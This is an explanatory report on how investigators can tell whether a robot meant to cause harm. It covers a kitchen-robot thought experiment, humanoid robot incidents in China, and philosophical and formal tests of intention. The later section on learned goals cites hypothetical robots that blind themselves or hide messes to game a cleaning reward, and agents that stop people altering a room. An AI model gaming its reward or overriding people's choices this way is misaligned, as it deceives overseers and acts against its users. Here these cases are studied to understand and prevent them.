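# Did the Robot Do It on Purpose? Inferring and Inspecting the Goals of Autonomous Machines

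## The question, and the robots it is asked about

Inferring a robot's goals means working out, from evidence, which outcomes its behaviour steers towards. People most often ask about a robot's goals after it has broken something or hurt someone, because they want to know whether it did so on purpose. For most of the history of robotics, they could have asked the programmer, who had written the robot's movements or the rules behind them. Many newer robots instead get their behaviour from training, in which engineers show a neural network examples of a task or score its attempts. Nobody wrote out the resulting behaviour, so the engineers may know little better than the owner what the robot is aiming at.

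Take a home robot clearing up a kitchen after dinner. It has two arms, a camera in its head and an instruction from its owner to clear the counter. Among the plates stands a glass vase. The robot reaches across, its forearm hits the vase, and the vase falls to the floor and breaks. The owner and a guest both see it happen, and at least six explanations fit what they see:

1. Breaking the vase was the end. Perhaps the network once practised on a recycling job in which smashed glass counted as success, and it still steers towards smashed glass.
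2. Breaking it was a means. A whole vase does not fit in the bin, and the pieces do.
3. The breakage was a side effect that the robot foresaw. Its software predicted that the quickest path for the arm would knock the vase over, and nothing in the software counted that against the path.
4. The breakage was a side effect that the robot did not foresee. A saucepan hid the vase from the camera, say.
5. The robot malfunctioned. The software picked a path well clear of the vase, and a worn elbow joint let the arm swing wide.
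6. A person was behind it. Someone was steering the arm from a distance, or the guest had earlier told the robot to get rid of the vase.

An *intended outcome* is part of the reason the machine acted as it did, either as an end or as a *means*, which is brought about because it helps to reach a further end. A *side effect* is an outcome that the action causes but that was not part of the reason for acting. It can be foreseen or unforeseen, and for a machine "foreseen" can simply mean that the software computed the outcome before the arm moved. A *malfunction* is a failure of sensing, computing or movement that prevents the robot from doing what its controller selected. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. A robot whose working camera had no view of the vase has not malfunctioned, because it did what its controller selected, although on poor information.

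The answer also depends on which outcome we ask about. Suppose the robot pushed the vase off the counter because a counter with nothing on it counts as clear. The push was then a means, and the breakage was a side effect. Two witnesses can therefore agree on everything that happened but disagree about whether the robot "meant it", if one is thinking of the push and the other of the breakage. Formal tests of intention make this distinction more precisely.

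Training adds another difficulty. A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does, and the *reward* is the score used in training to strengthen some behaviours over others. The outcome that the trained policy steers towards is its *learned goal*, which may match neither the reward nor the instruction. Suppose engineers rewarded empty counters, and the counters in training only ever held dishes. A policy that puts dishes away would have earned the same score as one that clears every object off the counter by any route. The two policies would behave differently only when something else, such as a vase, stood among the dishes. Even then, the owner could not tell from one broken vase which policy the robot had, because a worn elbow joint could also have made the robot knock the vase to the floor. This problem, in which the same evidence fits several different goals,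 is called *underdetermination*.

Investigators usually have more evidence than the pieces of the vase on the floor. They can set up the kitchen again with one feature changed, an *intervention*, and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. If the robot plans with a language model, they may be able to read its *chain of thought*, the text the model writes as it reasons before acting. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small model that extracts a given piece of information from the network's internal activity, such as whether the network registered the vase. Designers can help witnesses beforehand by giving the robot *legible motion*, movement that lets a watcher tell early what the arm is heading for. Which of these methods is worth trying depends on what was controlling the robot's movements when the vase fell.

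### Four kinds of control

The simplest arrangement is a *scripted routine*. Engineers fix the movements, or the rules for choosing them, before the robot leaves the factory, and a button or timer starts them. If a scripted arm hits a vase, there is no learned goal to look for. Any purpose in the movement belonged to whoever wrote or started the script, so the likely explanations are an unforeseen side effect, a malfunction or a person's doing. Obstacle detection complicates this a little, because the software may calculate that the arm will hit something and carry on.

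A *language-model planner* sits one level higher. The language model, a network trained on text, breaks "clear the counter" into steps and picks each step from a menu of skills that the robot already has. In SayCan, a system that Google researchers described in 2022, the software scores every skill on how useful it would be as the next step and how likely it is to succeed from the robot's current state, then multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product. With such a planner, the plan itself may list the vase as an item to remove, and somebody can read it there. But the plan doesn't specify how the arm moves, so a robot following the step "pick up the plate" may still hit a vase with its forearm on the way.

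*Vision-language-action models* remove much of that written layer. Such a model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The Californian company Figure described one design, Helix, in February 2025. A slower network interprets the scene and the instruction several times a second and passes the result, as a list of numbers, to a faster network that sets the joints 200 times a second. A goal of getting rid of the vase need not be written in words or in code. All six explanations remain possible, and the ones about ends and means are the hardest to check because an engineer cannot look up the goal.

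A robot may also be under *teleoperation*, meaning that a person controls it from a distance. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. A neural network may therefore be moving the arm at one moment and a remote operator ten minutes later. If the robot breaks something, a record of who or what was controlling it at that moment is better evidence than witnesses' memories.

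A person can also cause the harm without touching the controls. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine a distracted owner who orders a household robot to pour the olive oil, thinking the robot has already reached the dining table. It is still in the kitchen, so it pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. Briggs and Scheutz add that someone who understands a robot's limits could trick it into doing damage and make the result look like a malfunction.

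The word "autonomous" does little to sort these cases. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026) describes a display at China's televised Spring Festival Gala as "fully autonomous". Since the show had to run on cue, this presumably means that no person was steering the robots at the time, not that the robots decided what to perform.

### The vacuum cleaner and the kick

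In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor, and the *Telegraph* ran the story under a headline in which the machine "attacks" her hair. In *The Good, the Bad and the Robot*, the philosopher of technology Casas-Roma points out that the robot came across the hair while cleaning, began to suck it in and got stuck. He asks whether anyone would write that a hammer "attacked" a pedestrian when it fell from scaffolding, or that a footballer "attacked" a passer-by when he missed the ball and kicked them. Probably no one would, because readers see at once that there was no intention to attack. Robots are also wrongly credited with good intentions. In Casas-Roma's other example, a newspaper reported that a robot had used its "initiative" to save a little girl, when it had only been copying her movements.

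On 1 June 2026, a robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in Xinjiang. The facts are less clear than in the vacuum case. The robot wore a blue clown wig, children stood close around it with no barrier, and the boy was not seriously hurt. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) identifies the machine as "likely" a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. NDTV (2026) collected viewers' comments, including "That robot knew exactly what it was doing." The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining a system the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting its behavior on that basis. The stance works very well for a chess program. But onlookers' judgments of robots that do harm have known biases, and whether the stance was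 useful in Urumqi depends on how the robot was being controlled.

Sources disagree about how the robot was controlled. The Hong Kong reporter 林, in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, relays a statement from the boy's parent that the park's manager was operating the robot, and Futurism mentions remote control in passing. Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* describes a choreographed routine. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, likewise says such shows display programmed moves, and adds that robots like the G1 are still poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. One commenter quoted by NDTV asked who would be responsible if the robot were autonomous, but did not claim that it was. A subheading in Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, says engineers reported that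 the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article names no engineer and gives no support for the claim.

The robot could have been both "remotely operated" and "choreographed". Unitree's *Operational Guidance* (2024) explains that the G1 comes with the company's motion program installed and that a person uses the remote control to demonstrate its abilities. The technology site Stuff judged that the G1's martial-arts sequences are pre-programmed and leave it little room to react, but that it recovers from shoves in real time. China Services Info's *Robot made by Hangzhou-based Unitree wows with kung fu moves* (2025) reported that the company's own kung fu video already included a spinning kick in early 2025. Most likely, then, a person triggered a stored routine, balancing software kept the robot on its feet, and nothing in the machine picked out the boy. This is an inference. The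 AI Incident Database lists the exact cause as not established, and Mint reported that Unitree had not commented publicly on it.

Reports disagree even about the seconds after the kick. Mint reports that the robot stumbled, steadied itself and went on with its routine. 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, reports that it stopped at once and backed away. A robot running a stored sequence would be expected to carry on, and stopping might suggest a human operator, although the step backwards could equally have been the next move in the choreography.

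If the kick was a stored movement, it included no representation of the boy, so hitting him was not the robot's end, a means to one, or a side effect it foresaw. The hit could have been a side effect that nobody foresaw, or a malfunction, as some viewers guessed, suggesting that the leg had extended further than it should. The same list of explanations also applies to the operator, though none of the reports gives any reason to think that the operator meant to hit anyone.

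Other G1 videos show how much of a robot's behavior can come from people. In December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, a G1 that was copying a man's movements in real time kicked him when it copied his own kick. In August 2026, 新浪新闻's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？实为印尼团队营销表演* traced a widely shared clip, supposedly of a G1 running out of control and hitting people in China, to an Indonesian marketing team that admitted planning it.

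### What turns on the answer

The answer matters first for choosing a repair. A worn elbow needs a new joint, while a policy that sweeps counters bare needs retraining, and neither repair fixes the other problem. Loose wording obscures the difference. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an AI-generated summary in that organisation's incident monitor, describes both a fault and an intention in its title, though a robot that lunges because a sensor has failed is not attacking anybody. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes a dancing robot's failure to detect a child and stop to an "AI malfunction". If nobody had built the routine to look for children, no part was broken, and the remedy is to add that ability or put up a fence.

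The owner of the vase also wants to know what the robot will do next. If it knocked the vase off to clear the counter, the fruit bowl is at risk tomorrow, and moving the bowl to the back of the counter may only make the robot reach further. If the robot's elbow is worn, only things within a few centimetres of the arm are at risk, but in every room. If a remote worker was careless, the risk depends on who works the next shift.

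Blame also depends on the explanation, but people assign it long before they have one. In the Urumqi case, viewers divided it between the park, which had put up no barrier, and the parents, who had let the boy stand so close. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) already included a footnote asking users to keep "a sufficient safe distance". The park posted a video of the robot wearing a note that read "I was wrong", with the blame passed on to its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng. The caption, which the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) reproduced, was written as the robot's first-person confession to being the culprit. It was a joke, but Casas-Roma cites a 1992 argument by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn that treating technology as if it were human can let the responsible people escape blame.

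In November 2025, a Unitree robot performing at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (China Newsweek, 2026), the museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and worked the controls wrongly. It did not mention the robot's goals. A man who runs robot shows at another park told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that operators do not know what would count as compliance because the industry has no common standard. The girl's family has asked several times for the operator's qualifications and training records but has not received them.

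## How theory separates an intended outcome from a side effect

When the museum in Xiangyang said that its operator had misjudged the distance, it was distinguishing the show the operator intended from the injury that came with it. Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to define this distinction for people, and computer scientists have turned some of their answers into formulas for machines. To use the formulas, an investigator has to know what results the machine expected from each available action and how it ranked those results. Whether a trained network has expectations and rankings at all is a separate question. This section assumes for now that the kitchen robot's software predicts the results of several possible movements, scores those results and picks the movement with the highest score.

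### Anscombe's "Why?"

Kieran Setiya explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "intention" can mean a plan for the future, the purpose with which someone acts, or doing something intentionally. If a robot breaks a vase while reaching across a counter, its owner wants to know whether it broke the vase intentionally. Under most theories, the answer depends on the robot's purpose in reaching across the counter.

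The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe set this pattern in her short book *Intention* (1957). She proposed that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'why?' has application", as quoted in the blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009). In that sense, "why?" is a request for a reason. A man who jumps at a loud bang can say what made him jump, but he had no reason for jumping. A person can also reject the question by replying that they did not know they were doing the thing. According to the blog post, Anscombe was willing to ascribe intentions to animals without language, so on her view an agent need not be able to answer aloud.

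The reply "I did not know I was doing that" led her to argue that the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing but not that the plank belongs to Smith, so he can explain why he is sawing but not why he is sawing Smith's plank. A robot's single sweep of the arm might likewise be intentional as "reaching for the plate" and as "pushing the vase aside" but not as "breaking a wedding present".

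Repeatedly asking why an agent is doing something produces a series of answers. A robot moves its arm to push a vase, pushes the vase to open a path, and opens the path to reach a plate. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that these answers reverse the order in which an agent reasons from end to means, so a planner would start with the plate and work back to the arm. An outcome that has no place in the series is a side effect, even if the agent knew about it. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If he wants the people inside dead, "to poison them" belongs in the series. If he knows about the poison but only wants his wages for pumping, it doesn't, and Anscombe concludes that he does not poison them intentionally, though many courts would judge him more harshly.

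### Double effect and the two bombers

Catholic moral philosophers have used the same distinction since Thomas Aquinas to decide what a person may do. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). Delaney's *The Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four conditions: the ultimate end is good, the means are at worst neutral, the agent does not intend the bad effect, and the bad effect is in proportion to the good. Only the third condition helps determine what the robot meant to do, since the others concern whether it should have done it.

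The American philosopher Michael Bratman used a wartime example from this debate to study intention itself. Terror Bomber bombs a school because the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, and both raids weaken the enemy equally. In a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says that someone can accept the difference between intending a means and expecting a side effect without believing that it carries so much moral weight.

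*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* describes three ways in which an agent plans around an outcome it intends. First, the agent works out how to bring the outcome about. Terror Bomber, who intends to kill the children, has to find out when they will be in school, while Strategic Bomber, who only expects their deaths as a side effect, has no need to know. Second, the agent rejects plans that conflict with the outcome. If each man considers moving some troops and realises that the move would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children, Terror Bomber has to drop the idea, but Strategic Bomber can go ahead. Third, the agent keeps trying to achieve the outcome. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target and Strategic Bomber doesn't.

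The marks apply fairly well to the kitchen example. A robot that intends to get the vase out of its way has to decide which side to push it from. It cannot also plan to hold the vase steady with its other hand. If the vase wobbles and stays upright, the robot pushes again. A robot that merely predicted the fall has nothing more to do when the vase stays up, except perhaps correct the prediction. Anscombe had drawn a similar contrast, which Thompson summarises, between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. If the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes the list.

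### Two kitchens

Bratman's marks are hard to apply to a machine that acts once, in half a second, and never has to revise a plan. The formal definitions use a different idea. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) says roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome.

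In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not set the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still set the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

We can also do the test with numbers. Suppose that the robot's score, or *utility*, is 20 minus the number of seconds it takes to fetch a plate, and that breaking a vase does not affect the score. The fast action takes 10 seconds and breaks the vase, for a score of 10. The careful action takes 14 seconds and spares the vase, for a score of 6. The robot picks the fast action.

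In kitchen one, the vase stands beside the route. The fast action swings the elbow wide and hits it. The careful action keeps the elbow in and moves the arm slowly, which takes 14 seconds whether or not there is a vase. If the vase were guaranteed to break whatever the robot did, the careful action would still score only 6 against the fast action's 10, so the robot would still prefer the fast one. The breakage is therefore a side effect, because the robot did not choose the fast action in order to break the vase.

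In kitchen two, the vase stands between the hand and the plate. The fast action pushes straight through it, while the careful action goes around anything in the way, which adds 4 seconds. If the vase were gone from the start, the careful action would need no detour, so it would also take 10 seconds and score 10. The fast action would then have no advantage, which means that the robot chose it to remove the vase, as a means of reaching the plate sooner.

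| | Kitchen one: vase beside the route | Kitchen two: vase on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Fast action | 10 | 10 |
| Careful action | 6 | 6 |
| Careful action, with the loss of the vase guaranteed | 6 | 10 |
| Loss of the vase | side effect | means |

A witness would have seen much the same thing in both kitchens: an arm moved quickly towards a plate and a vase broke.

Ward and colleagues write the comparison as an inequality:

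$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U\Big]\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the policy that the agent followed, here the fast action.
- π̂ is an alternative policy from a *reference set*, a list of things the agent could have done instead. Here it is the careful action.
- The bold **U** is the set of things the agent scores, and the sum adds them up. The robot scores only its time.
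- E stands for the expected total, meaning the average over the ways things might turn out, with each weighted by how probable the agent takes it to be. Nothing in the two kitchens depends on chance, so the expected total is simply the score.
- **Y** is the set of outcomes under test. The subscript π on **Y** means that these outcomes keep the values they had under the policy that the agent followed, even though the agent is now following the alternative.
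- **W** specifies the circumstances in which the guarantee applies.

The left side is what the agent expected from its own policy, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in **Y** came about anyway. The inequality fails in kitchen one, where 10 would have to be no greater than 6, but holds in kitchen two, where 10 has to be no greater than 10. Ward and colleagues also require that **Y** contain the outcome in question and that neither **Y** nor **W** contain anything superfluous. Without the second requirement, an investigator could add any side effect to a genuine aim and call both intended.

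They also prove a result that explains why the two kitchens differ. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through the outcome, to something it scores. In kitchen two, the chain runs from the push to the missing vase to the seconds saved. In kitchen one, the vase has no effect on the time, so the chain stops at the broken glass.

The calculation depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Suppose the software in kitchen one slows the arm only when the camera sees something breakable nearby. If the vase were gone from the start, the careful action would also take 10 seconds, and the inequality would imply that the robot intended to get rid of the vase. That seems mistaken, because the vase's fall doesn't help the fast swing. An investigator therefore has to decide whether "the careful action" means a fixed movement or a rule that adapts to what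 is on the counter, and whether the guarantee takes effect before or after the arm moves.

The guarantee can also create a scenario that makes little sense. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises this objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition with the example of a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance. Applying the definition requires knowing how much he would value a payout for a plane that never exploded. A robot's scoring software may assign a number to such a case, but nobody will have checked that the number is meaningful.

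Ward and colleagues kept most of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but replaced its last step, under which an agent intends the best result that it considers possible. They illustrate the problem with a video recommender that scores a point whenever the user watches. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender a high score although it cannot send anyone to sleep. Under the older definition, the recommender intends people to "watch" by falling asleep, because that is its best possible result, but does not intend the ordinary viewing that it causes. Ward and colleagues fix this with **W**, which leaves out the occasions on which the recommendation made no difference. In the kitchen example, **W** would leave out an evening when a slamming door knocked the vase over before the arm arrived.

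### Several reasons at once

The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons for an action and either would be enough. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Tested one at a time, neither death counts as intended. The inequality therefore uses a set of outcomes. If both deaths were guaranteed, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, and no smaller set has that effect, so he intended both.

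Suppose a fruit bowl stands next to the vase in kitchen two, and each blocks the route by itself. If the vase alone were gone, the careful action would still have to go round the bowl and would still score 6. With both gone, it would score 10. The robot therefore removed both as means. Now suppose a teaspoon also fell to the floor. Adding it to the set leaves the score at 10, so the theory excludes it as a side effect.

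Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He turns down another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job, because he would have had the money either way.

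The choice of alternatives affects whether removing the vase counts as intended. Suppose the only alternative in kitchen two is standing still, which scores 0 because the robot never fetches the plate. Guaranteeing that the vase is gone doesn't raise that score, but guaranteeing that the plate arrives does so on its own. By this test, the robot intended to fetch the plate but no longer intended to remove the vase, although nothing about the robot has changed. To detect a means, the reference set has to include an action that would score higher if the means were already achieved. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest choosing the comparison by what is normal, such as doing nothing or doing what other people expect. That is reasonable for everyday talk about people, but in an investigation it would let the manufacturer and the owner each pick the comparison that suits them.

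### Breaking the vase, or only clearing the way?

In kitchen two, the robot gained 4 seconds because the vase was no longer in its path, not because the vase was broken. A defender of the robot could therefore say that it intended to clear the way and that breaking the vase was a side effect.

*The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the *closeness problem* as the difficulty of properly telling apart closely related parts of an action. In an example Philippa Foot discussed, cavers trapped behind a man stuck in the cave mouth blow him up with dynamite, then say they only wanted to remove him, not to kill him. Jonathan Bennett made the same point about the terror bomber, who needs the victims only to seem dead until the war is over. If such excuses work, hardly anyone intends any harm, and the doctrine of double effect forbids almost nothing.

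The formal definitions do not remove the problem, because the answer depends on how finely the modeller divides up the event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it kills a man and stops before it can reach five other people. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable stands for both, that person intended the death. They suggest that the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

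The same test applies to the vase. Suppose one variable records whether the way is clear and another records whether the vase is whole. Guaranteeing a clear way raises the value of the careful action to 10. Guaranteeing only that the vase is cracked, but still standing on the route, leaves it at 6. In this model the robot intended to clear the way, and the breakage was a side effect. If the model instead has a single variable, "vase destroyed", the robot intended the destruction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the choice of variables should follow the robot's own model, so the two variables should be separate if the software can represent a vase that has moved and is still in one piece.

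Separating the intended outcome from the side effect helps predict what the robot will do next. Suppose the vase had been plastic and had bounced. A robot that only wanted a clear route would carry on to the plate, while one that wanted to break the vase would go after the vase. Moving the next vase off the route would protect it from the first robot but not from the second.

The separation seems to excuse too much when it is used to assign blame, and Warren Quinn proposed an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his observation that in some of the cases the doctrine seems to condemn, the agent does not intend the harm itself or anything causally very close to it. He concluded that the moral difference lies between direct and indirect harmful agency. Roughly, an agent acts directly if it deliberately involves the victim in its plan and harm results from that involvement.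 The idea carries over to the vase, even though a vase is property and not a victim. The robot had a use for doing something to the vase in kitchen two, whether or not it was aiming to break the glass, but it had no such use in kitchen one.

### Direct and oblique intent

The owner of kitchen one may think "side effect" is too mild a term if the software calculated that the elbow would hit the vase and moved the arm anyway, even though the robot gained nothing from the breakage. Criminal lawyers have a separate category for such cases. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, sets out the English and American rules and adapts them for software.

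*Direct intent* covers what a person aims at, including the means. In 1960 an English court found that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. A person can directly intend an outcome even if it is unlikely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill. *Oblique intent* covers side effects that the person knew were virtually certain. The standard example is again the man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not need the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb goes off. Under the House of Lords' ruling in *Woollin*, a jury may find that such a person intended to kill only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and he realised it. The American Model Penal Code draws a similar line between acting "purposely" and acting "knowingly".

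Ward and colleagues say that their definition covers only direct intent. Ashton found the same limit in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, under which the bomber in the plane case intended the explosion and the payout but not the deaths. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it believes the side effect is almost certain given the action, or almost certain given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the deaths are very unlikely when the man plants it, but they are certain if he gets his money.

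Neither condition involves utility, so to show oblique intent an investigator needs the robot's predictions and evidence that it was aiming at something else, but not how it scored the results. If the software in kitchen one put the chance of breakage at 99 per cent, the robot obliquely intended the breakage, even though it is a side effect by Ward and colleagues' test. The two verdicts are compatible because the legal sense of "intended" includes outcomes the agent accepted as practically certain, while Ward and colleagues' sense covers only the agent's reasons for acting.

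If the predicted chance of breakage had been 30 per cent, the breakage would be neither directly nor obliquely intended. For a person, the legal question would then be recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and somebody has to decide what risk is reasonable. Ashton points out that small risks add up when software repeats an action many times. A robot that runs a 1 per cent risk of breaking something every evening has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one breakage in a year. The decision to run that policy for a year therefore makes a breakage close to virtually certain, even though no single reach does.

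Ashton's own definition of direct intent is less convincing. It has four conditions: the agent had alternatives, it could observe or infer the result, it could foresee that its action might cause the result, and it aimed at the result. But an agent meets the last condition if some other action was less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this makes the breakage in kitchen one directly intended, since the careful action was available and safer, and almost nothing would count as oblique intent. Ashton defends the condition by saying it reflects what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's intentions. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person and fires can hardly deny meaning to hurt them. The condition is a sensible rule of evidence, but using it as a definition erases the distinction between an aim and a foreseen side effect.

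### What the robot took to be true

The robot's intention depends on its own estimate of whether the vase blocks the route, which may be wrong. Suppose that in kitchen one a faulty depth reading places the vase in the middle of the route. The robot pushes it aside to save 4 seconds that it would have saved anyway. An investigator who measures the counter will conclude that the breakage was a side effect. But the robot removed the vase as a means, because its data matched the layout of kitchen two, where the vase does block the route.

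Ward and colleagues make the same point with an old example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill the man in the road, because he did not know who he was. In law, too, intention mostly depends on what the person believed. Ashton describes a bomber who buys a fake bomb from the police. It cannot explode, but he believes it might, so his intention is the same as if it were real. In 1960 the House of Lords held instead that a person intends the natural consequences of an action, judged by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. English law soon abandoned that rule because it brought murder too close to gross negligence.

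The definitions therefore apply to a machine only if something in it functions as a belief. Ashton lists ten requirements, including plans, actions to choose between, a causal model with which the agent predicts their results, and a preference for at least one state of the world over others. A stored kung fu routine does not meet them. If the robot in Urumqi was running one, the tests apply only to the person with the remote control.

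Software that predicts outcomes could be easier to judge than a person. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he intended. Someone with access to an algorithm can often look up the estimate it was using. But Ashton notes that some learning systems never explicitly calculate the outcome of an action, and instead learn from past rewards which action to take in each situation. If such a robot broke the vase, its logs might contain every joint angle and camera frame but no forecast about the vase, and the investigator would have no figure to put on either side of the inequality.

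## Whether a learned machine has a goal to find

The robot may have been aiming at something even if its log contains no forecast about the vase. A trained network may steer towards an outcome that isn't written anywhere in its code, much as a tennis player can aim for a corner without calculating the ball's path. It may also have no aim and just repeat movements that did well in training. To find out which, an investigator first has to decide what "the robot's goal" means, because people use the phrase for at least four different things.

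### Four candidates

| Candidate | In the kitchen | Where an investigator could look |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker wanted | Tidy kitchens and nothing broken | Design documents, interviews with engineers |
| What the user asked for | "Clear the counter" | The robot's record of commands |
| What training rewarded | One point for each object that leaves the counter | The training code |
| What the policy steers towards | Unknown | No document, only the robot's behaviour and the network itself |

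The reward can differ from what the maker wants because engineers have to turn a wish into something a computer can score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary robot that cleans an office and is rewarded when the office is free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. The user's request can differ from both the maker's wishes and the reward, because an owner who asks for a clear counter may be thinking only of the dishes.

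A less obvious problem is that the learned goal can differ from the reward. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, so that movements that scored well become more likely. This can work without the network containing a description of the reward, and researchers have trained policies that turned out to pursue something else once conditions changed. Once the robot is in somebody's kitchen, its software usually doesn't compute a reward.

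The network's design doesn't reveal the goal either. Engineers choose how many layers it has and how they connect, and this design stays the same while the arm goes from flailing about to putting plates away. Training changes the weights, which are millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

### A reward that leaves out the vase

Amodei and colleagues also describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. They call this implicit indifference. When the reward depends on only one feature of a room, the robot has no reason to protect the others and may wreck them for even a tiny gain in speed. The robot isn't trying to break vases either. If someone moves the vase half a metre out of the way, a robot that follows this reward will go past it.

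A penalty for breakage helps only if it is large enough. In kitchen two, the robot loses a point each second and going round the vase takes 4 extra seconds, so the detour scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 4 points. With a penalty of 3 points, pushing straight through still scores highest. The owner therefore cannot tell from one broken vase whether the reward ignored vases or penalized breaking them too lightly.

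Designers also cannot list everything that deserves a penalty, since a robot that can break a vase can also short out a socket or damage a wall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) therefore looks for a general habit of avoiding side effects, especially irreversible ones, and tests agents on a small puzzle inspired by the box-pushing game Sokoban. But general penalties can misfire. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that loses points for any change to the room will try to stop other people from changing it too. If it loses points for having too much influence over its surroundings, it might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The robot would then be breaking the vase as a means to an end, because of a rule meant to make it safer.

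Computer scientists often use "side effect" for any harm outside the assigned task. This report has so far used the term more narrowly, so that pushing a vase off the route to save time is a means, not a side effect, even if the reward doesn't depend on vases. We also can't infer what the policy learned from the fact that the reward leaves out vases. If every vase in training stood against a wall, the robot may have learned to keep away from walls and so to spare vases, although it earned no reward for sparing them.

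### Copying a movement without its purpose

Many robot policies learn by imitation instead. A person guides the robot through a chore by teleoperation while software records the camera images and the arms' movements. Engineers then train a network to reproduce the person's movement for each image. The training score measures how closely the network matches that movement, and may not reflect what the movement achieved.

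Suppose the demonstrator worked in kitchens where a vase stood in front of the plates, and she pushed it aside each time to reach them. The network learns that when a vase appears in the image, a leftward sweep of the forearm comes next, so it may make the same sweep in a kitchen with a vase but no plates. If her elbow also tended to drift outwards because the controls were awkward, the network will learn the drift too. She pushed the vase to reach the plates, but that need not be the robot's reason for pushing it.

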